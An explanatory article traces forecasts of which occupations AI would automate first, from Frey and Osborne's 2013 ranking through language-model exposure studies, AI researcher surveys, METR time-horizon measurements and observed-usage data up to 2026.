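# Which jobs AI was expected to automate first, 2013 to 2026

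## The expectation in 2013: routine and low-paid work first

Forecasts of automation rank occupations by how soon machines could take over their work. In the best-known one, published in September 2013, two Oxford researchers scored 702 American occupations and rated telemarketers, clerks and cashiers as likely to be automated and surgeons, teachers and choreographers as unlikely. Ten years later, large language models, which are AI systems that produce text and code, had led many forecasters to expect programming and office work to be automated early and most physical work late. Nearly all such rankings treat an occupation as a set of tasks. An accountant, for example, reconciles ledgers, prepares tax returns and talks to clients. The forecaster rates the tasks, or the abilities they require, and adds up the ratings.

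"Automated first" can mean that machines become technically able to do a job before they can do others, whatever the cost, that employers automate that job before others, or that its workers are the first to lose their jobs or find nobody hiring. The 2013 forecast was only about technical feasibility, and the three orders need not match. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) cites a 2015 survey in which only 18% of German firms were familiar with "Industrie 4.0", a government project for networked factories, and 4% had started such a project or were about to. Adoption need not reduce total employment, either. The paper also cites an estimate that computerisation added a net 11.6 million jobs across 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010, largely because more competitive firms sold more.

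### Routine tasks and Moravec's paradox

Economists already had a working theory of which tasks computers take over. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. They expected computers to replace workers in routine tasks, both manual, like moving a windshield into place on an assembly line, and cognitive, like a bookkeeper's calculations. They expected computers to make workers more productive in non-routine cognitive work such as legal writing, medical diagnosis and management, and to have little effect on non-routine manual work such as truck driving and janitorial services.

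The reasoning is that programmers can automate a task only if they can write down its rules. People do many things well without being able to state the rules they follow, a point Autor and colleagues took from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Their examples of tasks that no programmer could yet specify were driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque.

Their model puts this into one equation for the economy's output:

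Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Here L_R is routine labour, L_N is non-routine labour, C is computer capital and β is a number between 0 and 1. Routine labour and computers are added together, so one substitutes directly for the other, and the wage for routine work falls when computing gets cheaper. Non-routine labour multiplies that sum, so more computing makes non-routine labour more valuable and gives workers who can switch to it a reason to do so. American data from 1970 to 1998 fitted this model reasonably well. Measured in percentiles of the 1960 distribution, the average job's routine cognitive content fell from about 53 to 44, while its non-routine interactive content (managing, persuading) rose from about 51 to 62.

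In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that a one-year-old's perception and mobility were difficult or impossible to reproduce. He explained this paradox through evolution. Sight, balance and grasp have been refined over many millions of years, and people use them with so little effort that they underrate them. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec argued that it feels hard because people have not yet evolved to be good at it, not because it is intrinsically very difficult. His account implies that the oldest skills should be the hardest for engineers to copy.

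Moravec's paradox holds that perception and movement are harder to automate than reasoning, which implies that much manual work is safe and that people paid to reason are more at risk. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker drew that conclusion in 1994. He thought stock analysts and petrochemical engineers were in danger, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks were safe for the time being. People often confuse the paradox with the opposite prediction, that manual jobs will go first.

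The routine-task model matches Moravec's view of janitors but not his view of diagnosis and legal writing. Machines have been replacing manual workers in factories for two centuries, which is consistent with Moravec's paradox because a factory owner can arrange the parts so that the machine hardly needs to perceive anything. Autor and colleagues credit this point to Herbert Simon, who observed in 1960 that control over the environment is a substitute for flexibility.

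### How Frey and Osborne ranked 702 occupations

Carl Benedikt Frey and Maike Osborne, who produced the 2013 ranking, thought automation was no longer limited to routine work. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they pointed out that Google had announced self-driving Toyota Priuses in October 2010, only seven years after economists had used city driving as a standard example of a task that could not be programmed. With enough recorded examples, a machine-learning system could learn a pattern that nobody had written down as rules. Frey and Osborne therefore considered almost any task automatable already, given enough data, unless it required an ability that engineers did not know how to build. They called such abilities bottlenecks and named three.

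"The Future of Employment" (2013) identified three kinds of ability that were hard to automate. The first was perception and manipulation. Robots could not reliably identify and handle irregular objects in cluttered places such as homes, or recover after dropping something. The second was creative intelligence. Programs could already generate novelty, and the greater difficulty was stating what makes a new thing valuable clearly enough to encode it. The third was social intelligence, the ability to negotiate, persuade and care for people. Even in plain text, chat programs had so far failed to convince the judges of the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest in passing for human. The paper described occupations that relied heavily on any of these abilities as unlikely to be automated within a decade or two.

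Frey and Osborne began their estimates by judging 70 occupations by hand. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the occupations' descriptions in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of the tasks, skills and abilities that each occupation requires. They labelled an occupation 1 if they thought state-of-the-art equipment, with enough data, could do all of its tasks, and 0 otherwise. They labelled only the occupations they felt surest about. The published appendix lists 37 occupations labelled 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers, accountants and loan officers, and 33 labelled 0, including surgeons, clergy, plumbers and lawyers.

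Next they picked nine O*NET variables to represent the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represent perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represent creative intelligence. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others represent social intelligence. Most of these variables measure the level of skill or knowledge a job requires. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges quickly is medium and open-heart surgery is high.

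The remaining job was to carry the 70 labels over to the other 632 occupations, and for this they used a Gaussian process classifier. Imagine each occupation as a point in a space with nine dimensions, one for each variable. The classifier gives every point a hidden score, f, and assumes that points close together have similar scores. Occupations labelled 1 pull the score up in their neighbourhood, and occupations labelled 0 pull it down. The surface that results can bend, so that originality, for instance, might matter only in jobs that also call for persuasion. A simpler linear model cannot do that. The last step squeezes the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

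P = 1 / (1 + exp(−f))

If we ignore the classifier's uncertainty about f, we can calculate f from the published figures. The 4.2% for application software developers corresponds to an f of about −3.1, since 1/(1 + exp(3.1)) is a little over 4%. The 94% for accountants corresponds to an f of about +2.8. An f of zero gives 50%, which is also what the method is designed to return for an occupation unlike any of the labelled ones. A score near 50% can therefore mean that the evidence is mixed or that there is hardly any.

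| Occupation | Probability of computerisation | Risk band |
|---|---|---|
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 94% | High |
| Heavy truck drivers | 79% | High |
| Computer programmers | 48% | Medium |
| Electricians | 15% | Low |
| Graphic designers | 8.2% | Low |
| Mathematicians | 4.7% | Low |

Occupations that scored above 70% accounted for 47% of US jobs, a figure that became widely known. Frey and Osborne described these jobs as potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". Another 19% of jobs were in occupations that scored between 30% and 70%, and 33% were in occupations that scored below 30%. In 2015 the BBC used the estimates for a web tool called "Will a robot take your job?", according to a case study for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research.

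### Two waves, and where office work stood

Frey and Osborne read the probabilities as a rough timeline. In the first wave, computers would replace most workers in transport and logistics, most office and administrative staff, and workers in production, along with many in sales, services and construction. Progress would then slow while engineers worked on the problems of perception and handling that protected repair and maintenance jobs. A second wave would reach management, education, health care, science, engineering and the arts only once machines had creative and social intelligence.

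Pay and schooling both fell steeply as the probability of automation rose. This pattern departed from the recent past and from the routine-task model. Routine jobs had clustered in the middle of the pay scale, and computers had been reducing employment there while it grew at both ends. The share of American working hours in low-paid service occupations had risen by 30% between 1980 and 2005. Frey and Osborne now expected computers to replace mainly low-paid work, and they advised workers to acquire creative and social skills.

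The ranking also fits poorly with Moravec's argument. The occupations Pinker had called safe were now among the most exposed, with groundskeeping workers at 95% and receptionists and restaurant cooks at 96%. Chemical engineers scored 1.7% and financial analysts 23%. Although dexterity was a bottleneck to automation in the theory, it protected few jobs in the fitted model.

The 2013 forecast put office work in the first wave of automation, alongside factory work. Bookkeeping clerks and credit analysts scored 98%, and insurance underwriters and tax preparers scored 99%. Several of these are well-paid professions. The model rated work as low-risk if it required a high level of originality, persuasion or similar skills, which is a smaller category than white-collar work.

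Software is the oddest case because the paper's text and its model's estimates conflict. Frey and Osborne wrote that the work of software engineers "may soon largely be computerisable". Programs could already find bugs automatically and tune design choices, and large databases of code might allow algorithms to learn to write programs to a human's specification. Frey and Osborne expected such algorithms to eventually improve on human programmers, much as automatically optimised compilers had overtaken hand-written ones. Yet their model gave application developers a 4.2% probability of computerisation and systems developers 13%. None of the 70 hand-labelled occupations was a computing job, so the model based both estimates only on the nine ratings and didn't take the text's evidence about code into account.

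### What the accuracy score measured

Frey and Osborne tested their method by training the classifier on a random half of the 70 labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. Over 100 random splits, the average area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) was 0.894. The AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 above a randomly chosen one labelled 0. A perfect classifier gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. The linear model got 0.827.

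The classifier was good at recovering Frey and Osborne's own labels. If the group in Oxford had misjudged what machines would soon be able to do, a high AUC would show only that they had misjudged it consistently. The same workshop had informed both the labels and the choice of bottlenecks, so some agreement between the two was to be expected. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that whether an occupation is truly computerisable can be judged only once it has been computerised. They claimed that the results were robust to the choice of the 70 occupations, but randomly splitting one panel's labels into training and test halves cannot show how a different panel would have labelled the same occupations.

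The panel labelled waiters and waitresses 0, meaning not automatable, but the finished model gave them 94%. Hunters and trappers, also labelled 0, got 77%, and maids, another 0, got 69%. In the appendix, six of the 70 labelled occupations fall on the opposite side of 50% from their label. Frey and Osborne regarded this smoothing as a virtue, since the pattern in the bulk of the data could correct mistaken labels. It may have done so, but these were the occupations they had been most confident about. The AUC cannot show whether the panel was wrong about waiters or the nine ratings miss something about waiting tables.

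"The Future of Employment" acknowledged other limits. It did not estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. It left out wages, equipment prices and labour shortages, although cheap labour can delay automation for a long time. It also left out regulation and public resistance, at a time when California and Nevada were still changing their laws to allow driverless cars. It considered only the mix of jobs that existed in 2010. It disclaimed any prediction of how many years the bottlenecks would last, which is hard to reconcile with its statements elsewhere about the next decade or two. Because its probabilities referred to the automation of whole occupations, they did not account for computers that do part of a job and free the worker for the rest.

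### The objection from tasks

Arntz and colleagues based their criticism on that last point. People with the same job title often do different things, and many in occupations rated high-risk do some work that is hard to automate. Bookkeeping clerks had an automation risk score of 98%, but only 24% of them did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, who scored 92%, the share was 4%.

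"The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries" (2016) used PIAAC, an international survey in which adults report what they do at work, to estimate automatability for individual workers. It first assigned the 2013 probabilities to the American respondents. Because the survey recorded occupations only in broad groups, each person received several candidate scores, and a statistical procedure gave more weight to those that best fitted the person's tasks and characteristics. The paper then estimated how automatability varied with tasks and with characteristics such as education and income, and used the results to predict a score for each worker. Most of the extreme scores moved towards the middle. Only 9% of American workers had a predicted probability of automation above 70%, compared with 47% in the 2013 study. Across 21 OECD countries, the average share above 70% was also 9%, ranging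 from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria.

Some of that drop may be an artefact, because predictions from a regression generally vary less than the scores they are fitted to, so fewer will pass a fixed threshold even if the jobs are the same. Later estimates were in between. IFOW's *Automation and the future of work*, a reply by Frey and Osborne to the competing estimates, cites an OECD study that put 14% of jobs at high risk and a further 32% at a risk of between 50% and 70%.

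The objection changed the total much more than it changed the order. Arntz and colleagues published no new ranking of occupations, and they started from the 2013 scores, so their results still depended on the judgements behind those scores. Risk still fell with education: 44% of American workers with only lower secondary schooling were above the line, compared with 19% of those who had finished upper secondary and at most 1% of university graduates. The share above the line also fell with income, to zero in the top quarter of earners. Selling and working with one's hands or fingers raised a worker's predicted score. Giving presentations and influencing people lowered it sharply, and time spent using a programming language lowered it about as much.

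## 2016 to 2023: language models turn attention to office and creative work

### Patents as a forecast, 2019

Years before ChatGPT, some economists expected AI to reach well-paid office work. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2019), Michael Webb, then at Stanford University, made his forecast by comparing the text of patents with the text of job descriptions, rather than relying on a panel's opinion of what machines would soon be able to do. If many AI patents describe diagnosing diseases, for example, and that is one of a doctor's listed tasks, doctors get a high score for AI. Economists call this kind of score exposure. It indicates how much of an occupation's work a technology could do or greatly speed up, and a high score does not mean that jobs will disappear.

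Webb scored occupations by their overlap with patents for three technologies. Low-wage jobs overlapped most with patents for robots, middle-wage jobs with patents for software, and high-wage jobs with patents for AI. A later version of the paper checked the method against history and found that occupations scored as highly exposed to earlier software and industrial robots had gone on to lose employment and pay. This is a harder test than Frey and Osborne's in 2013, which measured agreement with their own labels. The result supports the prediction for AI only if AI patents lead to products, and those products to job losses, roughly as the earlier patents did.

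Three researchers at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published findings on both sides of this divide in 2019. In January, Brookings (2019) forecast that automation would affect the lowest-paid roles most. Jobs that required less than a bachelor's degree had an average automation potential of 55%, against 24% for jobs that required one, though the researchers added that AI might begin to put pressure on some better-paid work. By November, Muro, Whiton and Maxim (2019) had applied Webb's scores in *What Jobs Are Affected by AI?*, and the ranking by education was reversed. People with bachelor's degrees were more than five times as exposed to AI as people with only a high-school education, according to Brookings' summary of the findings, *What jobs are affected by AI*. For people with graduate or professional degrees, the ratio was almost four. Factory production workers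 were also highly exposed.

The two reports, published ten months apart, are compatible because the first covered automation in general and the second covered only AI. But readers would have drawn opposite conclusions from them about whether a degree protected workers.

### What the new models could do

Frey and Osborne had thought the main obstacle to automating creative work was the need to spell out what makes a new thing valuable. Language models got around this obstacle. Developers train them to predict the next word in vast amounts of human writing, and the models learn what good prose or a working program tends to look like without anyone defining it.

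OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) could write passable articles, verse and dialogue from a short instruction or a few examples. Codex (2021), a version of GPT-3 trained further on public code, turned English descriptions into short programs. It powered Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types. In April 2022 OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, which made photorealistic images from typed descriptions such as "a corgi on a beach" (Kahn, 2022, *Move over, Photoshop*). ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and could hold a conversation on almost any subject, a clear advance on the chat programs that Frey and Osborne had judged inadequate.

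These abilities surprised people building the systems. In *The Future of AI Research with Sam Altman of Open AI* (2021), a conversation published by the data company Scale AI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the power of large models trained on unlabelled data had surprised most of the world, including OpenAI. In *AI for the Next Era* (2022), the investor Reid Hoffman told Altman it was particularly surprising that a model trained on the internet could program.

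On the day DALL-E 2 launched, Altman published a short post, *DALL•E 2*, about what the model implied for jobs. He wrote that a decade earlier, the conventional wisdom was that AI would affect physical labour first, then cognitive labour, and then "maybe someday" creative work, but that "it now looks like it's going to go in the opposite order." His evidence, which implied that AI would affect illustrators before programmers, was that DALL-E 2 could produce a complete work, whereas Copilot was still "very far" from creating a full program.

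At a 2014 conference, Sam Altman said that computers were nowhere near being any good at cases that call for judgment, creativity or empathy (Jones, 2023, *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI*). At the same conference in October 2023, he conceded that "creativity has been easier for AI than people thought".

The order people remember is simpler than the actual forecasts. Frey and Osborne had already put routine office work in their first wave of automation in 2013, and forecasts in 2022 still put it early. The larger changes were that creative and highly skilled mental work was now expected to be automated sooner, and manual work later. Altman was also promoting a product that day, and the post compares what two tools could make but contains no evidence about anyone's employment.

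### Eloundou and colleagues count exposed tasks

In March 2023, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues published a new ranking of occupations in *GPTs are GPTs*. They considered whether a language model could help with each of the 19,265 tasks that O*NET lists for 1,016 occupations. Three of the four researchers had OpenAI affiliations. The title is a pun, meaning that generative pre-trained transformers, the family of models behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose technologies like printing or the steam engine.

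Their test was about time. A task counts as exposed if a language model could cut the time a person needs for it by at least half, with no loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about. Each task got one of three labels:

- E0, not exposed: the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1, exposed directly: the model alone, through something like ChatGPT, can halve the time.
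- E2, exposed with added software: the model alone cannot halve the time, but developers could build a tool on top of it that would.

The second and third labels differ in how much guesswork they require. A rater can try an E1 task in ChatGPT. An E2 label is a judgement about a product that may not exist, and Eloundou and colleagues therefore calculated three scores for each occupation, which treat E2 tasks differently:

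α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

Here E1 and E2 are the shares of the occupation's tasks with each label. For example, an occupation might have ten equally important tasks, of which three are exposed directly, four are exposed with added software and three are not exposed. Its α is 0.3, because α excludes the software-dependent tasks. Its β is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, and its ζ is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

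The best-known results, which use β, are that about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. Because β gives half weight to software-dependent tasks, an occupation can reach the 10% line if future software could speed up a fifth of its tasks, even if ChatGPT could speed up none. The 19% figure is just as sensitive to the weighting. By the human ratings, only 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed under α, and up to 49% had half or more under ζ.

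Exposure tended to rise with pay, although many low-paid jobs scored high and many well-paid ones scored low. It was higher in occupations that rely on programming and writing, and lower in those that rely on science and critical thinking. Programming had the strongest association with exposure of any skill. The occupation where programming mattered most would have a β about 0.62 higher than one where it mattered least, if their other skills were similar. In Frey and Osborne's model, by contrast, application developers had been among the workers safest from automation.

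### How far the ratings can be trusted

The researchers themselves labelled activities that plainly needed physical effort or dexterity. They hired annotators experienced in reviewing the output of OpenAI's models to label most of the rest. GPT-4 then did its own labelling, using a slightly reworded version of the same instructions.

Human raters and GPT-4 agreed fairly well on which tasks language models might eventually speed up, but poorly on which ones ChatGPT could already speed up. Their labels for direct exposure (E1) matched on about 80.8% of tasks. People gave the E1 label to about 15% of tasks and GPT-4 gave it to about 14%, so random labeling at those rates would produce agreement on roughly 75% (0.15 × 0.14 + 0.85 × 0.86). The correlation between their labels was only 0.22. When E2 tasks also counted as exposed, agreement was 82.1%, compared with about 50% expected by chance,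 and the correlation was 0.65.

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses. Their annotators knew language models well but were unfamiliar with most of the occupations. O*NET's task lists may leave out things that competent workers do without thinking of them as tasks. Counting every task equally also produced some odd results, such as a fairly high score for barbers. The rating covers what a model could speed up, not when employers would use it or whether they would then need fewer people.

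With those cautions, a comparison with 2013 shows which occupations moved.

| Occupation | 2013: probability of automation | 2023: share of tasks exposed (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 3.8% | 82.5% (human ratings) |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 82.4% (human ratings) |
| Proofreaders | 84% | 95.5% (GPT-4's ratings) |
| Restaurant cooks | 96% | Low |
| Carpenters | 72% | Low |
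| Motorcycle mechanics | 79% | Low |

The columns use different scales, so only the order of jobs within each column can be compared. The 2013 figure is the probability that machines could do the whole job. The 2023 figure is the share of tasks that a person could finish in half the time, so a writer with 82.5% of tasks exposed might just write more. Writers moved from near the bottom to near the top, and cooks moved in the opposite direction. Proofreaders stayed in place because checking text against known rules had already looked automatable in 2013.

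Some of the change between the two studies arises because they assessed different technologies. Frey and Osborne considered every kind of computer-controlled equipment, including robots, while Eloundou and colleagues considered only language models and software built on them. The low score for cooks in 2023 therefore means that the technology then improving fastest had little use in a kitchen. It is not evidence that kitchen robots had become less likely.

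### What AI researchers expected

In a series of surveys over the same years, people in the field revised their forecasts of AI progress. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote in 2016 to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The respondents estimated when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. The figures below are the number of years until AI would have an even chance of reaching a milestone, according to the combined forecast.

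| Milestone in the 2016 survey | Years from 2016 |
|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee | 5.6 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 8.2 |
| Assemble any LEGO set with general-purpose robot hardware | 8.4 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 9.6 |
| Produce a song indistinguishable from a new one by a given artist | 10.8 |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 33 |

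Physical skills are near the front of this list. The researchers expected machines to fold laundry by about 2022, before machines could write a simple sorting program. They expected AI to write a school essay by 2026, but ChatGPT was doing so in 2022. For whole occupations, they expected AI to outperform truck drivers by 2027, retail salespeople by 2031 and surgeons by 2053. Between 24 and 52 people answered each milestone question, so small gaps between the dates mean little.

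The next survey rounds came in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT, and in October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They widened the pool to six publication venues and got 2,778 responses, about four times as many as in 2022 and 15% of the people they reached. The questions were about technical feasibility, and a milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year, whether or not it would choose to.

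Researchers' forecasts changed most for the date when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. That date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, despite the release of GPT-3 and Codex, but by 2023 it was 2047. For the 32 individual tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the average date moved by only one year, with 21 tasks expected earlier and 11 later. ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' general expectations much more than their expectations for particular tasks.

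Forecasts for specific milestones moved unevenly. The 2023 survey included a far harder coding task than writing a sorting program, building a complete payment-processing website from scratch, and respondents gave AI at least an even chance of doing it by 2028. The date for the imitation pop song was also 2028, almost unchanged since 2016. The forecast for publishable mathematics fell from 43 years away in 2016 to 22 years away in 2023. The 2022 date for laundry had passed without success, and the new respondents expected AI to manage it within ten years. They expected AI to be able to wire a new house, a task not on the 2016 list, in 17 years.

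In 2023 the researchers had not adopted Altman's reversed order. They expected robots to be able to wire a house five years before AI could prove theorems for the top mathematics journals. Some also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become fully automatable. O*NET's "Computer and Mathematical" group was the most common answer, with 91 responses, followed by scientists with 77. No group of manual occupations was in the top five. Respondents may well have been thinking of their own profession, and a job can be among the last to become fully automatable even if machines take over most of its tasks early.

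All of these dates depended heavily on how the question was worded. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of every task, the answer was 2047. When they asked about every occupation, it was 2116, although the two events should be nearly the same. For the every-task question, respondents who estimated the probability of success by given years arrived at a date 34 years away, while those who named the year for a given probability arrived at one 17 years away. Comparisons between rounds are safer than any single date because the questions stayed mostly the same. A further round took place in 2024, and Grace wrote in July 2025, in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), that its results should be out soon.

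### Frey and Osborne look again

Ten years after their ranking, Frey and Osborne reconsidered it in "Generative AI and the Future of Work". They accepted that language models had made meaningful progress on creativity and social interaction, two of the three abilities they had expected machines to lack. Their main revision was a new rule of thumb. In the Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets*, Frey said that if people can do a task remotely, AI can potentially automate it. This rule covers a lot of skilled office work that the 2013 model had rated as low-risk.

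In *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*, Frey and Osborne kept their three bottlenecks in a narrower form. They argued that social intelligence now protected work done in person, especially work built on long relationships. If a machine writes everyone's love letters, they wrote, the first date matters more. On creativity, they repeated their 2013 argument about goals. A model can imitate Shakespeare because it can train on his works, but someone who wants a new kind of play cannot say what the model should optimise. Frey told Meyer (2023), in *‘Generative AI is not yet an automation technology’*, that the technology was suited to "sequels rather than breakthroughs". Even if he is right, this may offer little protection to most creative workers, who are seldom paid to produce breakthroughs.

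For physical work, Osborne stressed the consequences of mistakes. Neural networks make many mistakes, and nobody can fully explain their decisions, so he expected companies to use them in customer service and in simplified settings such as warehouses well before trusting them to drive.

Frey and Osborne also thought that the models would still need people, because those of 2023 relied on someone to prompt them and to select, check and edit their output. They did not expect this to change soon without a major breakthrough. They argued that developers had already used much of the internet as training data, that machine-written text would degrade what was left, that chips would improve more slowly from about 2025, and that training used a lot of energy.

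Programming ability, at least, kept improving faster than experts expected. In a later survey, reported in forecastingresearch's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 33% on a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one edition of the test soon after the survey closed, though later editions may be harder.

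Frey and Osborne expected the first effect on many workers to be lower pay. Generative AI helps a poor writer produce average work, which lets more people compete for the same jobs. Meyer compared this with Uber, which brought more drivers into the taxi trade and pushed down earnings without eliminating the job. Frey and Osborne declined to publish a new figure to replace their 47% estimate.

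## 2024 to 2026: programming first, and what happened to jobs

When Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, many still expected computing and mathematics to be among the last occupations that machines would fully automate. Over the next three years, many forecasters came to expect programming to be automated first, mainly because of how developers train and use language models.

Programmers have published a lot of code, along with the comments, bug reports and corrections that explain it, and language models learn from this material. The work also happens on a computer, so a model that can open files, run commands and read error messages doesn't need a robot body. Unlike practising medicine, writing most software requires no licence, and *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes software as a sector with very few regulatory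 barriers. AI companies also employ many programmers, who can try each new model on real work and use the time it saves them to build the next one.

A computer can also check much of the work. Frey and Osborne saw the lack of a clear standard of success as an obstacle to automating creative work, but programmers often supply such a standard by writing tests that the program must pass. These tests suit reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and developers adjust it so that successful attempts become more likely. When tests can grade the attempts, a company can run huge numbers of them without paying anyone to read the results. Epoch AI, a research group, found that several measures of AI progress accelerated around when the first "reasoning" models came out in 2024. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

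AI scores on software engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024, according to figures cited in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026).

### How long a task models can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the successful ones take. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results:

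P = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (log h − log t)))

Here P is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time a skilled person needs, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed 50% of the time. The hours measure difficulty for people, and the model is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that they were doubling about every 3.6 months by November 2026. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Their horizon is now up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable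 answers.

The pace surprised some specialists. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour horizon for the end of the year. By March the longest measured horizon had jumped from about five hours to about 12. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecasts for software much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. November's 27 hours is close to the January forecast, but the change of tasks makes the two hard to compare.

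The trend is more reliable than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the calculation to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the differences between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

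A model with a 27-hour horizon may still be unable to replace an employee for three working days. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The people METR times are also new to the material and would be faster if they knew the project. Most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score, and METR found that models do worse on messier tasks.

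Some of METR's November tests required judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared forecasts based on METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the forecast task lengths at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Because his comparison uses extrapolated horizons, it is better evidence about those forecasts than about METR's measurements.

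### Forecasts for office work

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He thought unemployment might reach 10% to 20%. He described a possible future in which the economy grows by 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs".

In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times that most white-collar tasks done at a computer would be "fully automated" within 12 to 18 months. His examples were lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff.

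Amodei forecast job losses only in junior roles. Suleyman forecast that AI would do tasks at every level of seniority, but a firm could automate most of an accountant's tasks and still keep the accountant. Suleyman's forecast runs to August 2027 and Amodei's to May 2030, so it is too early to say that either has failed. Both men lead businesses that sell AI, although Amodei presented his forecast as a warning.

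Opinion surveys show a less complete reversal. In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked American adults and AI experts which occupations would have fewer jobs because of AI over the next 20 years, and it published the results in April 2025. About half of each group named software engineers, and 73% of each named cashiers. The groups differed most over truck drivers, named by 62% of the experts but only 33% of the public, so more experts still expected losses in trucking than in software.

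Pew asked a similar question in 2017 about which jobs robots or computers would probably take over within people's lifetimes. About half of the public chose software engineers then too, and about three-quarters chose fast-food workers. The wording and time span differ, but there is little sign that language models made the public more worried about programmers.

### What people use AI for

In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published a measure of what people already use AI for, which they called observed exposure. They started from Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of which tasks a language model could speed up, and counted a task as covered only if people also used Claude for it at work often enough to show up in Anthropic's records.

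A covered task gets a weight of 1 if Claude fully automates it and 0.5 if a person does it with Claude's help. Massenkoff and McCrory then average these weights across the tasks in each occupation, in proportion to the time workers spend on each task. Suppose a clerk spends 40% of the day on tasks that Claude does alone, 20% on tasks done with its help and the rest on tasks that never appear in the data. The clerk's observed exposure is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, or 50%.

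Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%. Customer service representatives were second, and data entry keyers scored 67%. Data entry had also been near the top of Frey and Osborne's 2013 ranking, but programmers had been in the middle, with a 48% risk of automation. Thirty percent of American workers, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics, had no observed exposure. The most exposed quarter of workers earned 47% more on average than those with no exposure, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed group. In Frey and Osborne's ranking, by contrast, risk had fallen as pay and education rose.

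Even in computing, use is far below what the ratings treat as feasible. Language models could speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations as a whole, but Claude covered only 33%. Anthropic suggests reasons including legal constraints and the need for particular software or for a person to check the result. Some of the gap comes from the scoring, since a task that people always do with Claude's help can count for no more than half.

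The measure uses only one company's data, so it leaves out everything people do with ChatGPT, Gemini and other systems. Programmers use Claude heavily, which probably raises their score relative to occupations whose workers prefer a competitor. The feasibility ratings also date from early 2023, before most of the progress that METR measured.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

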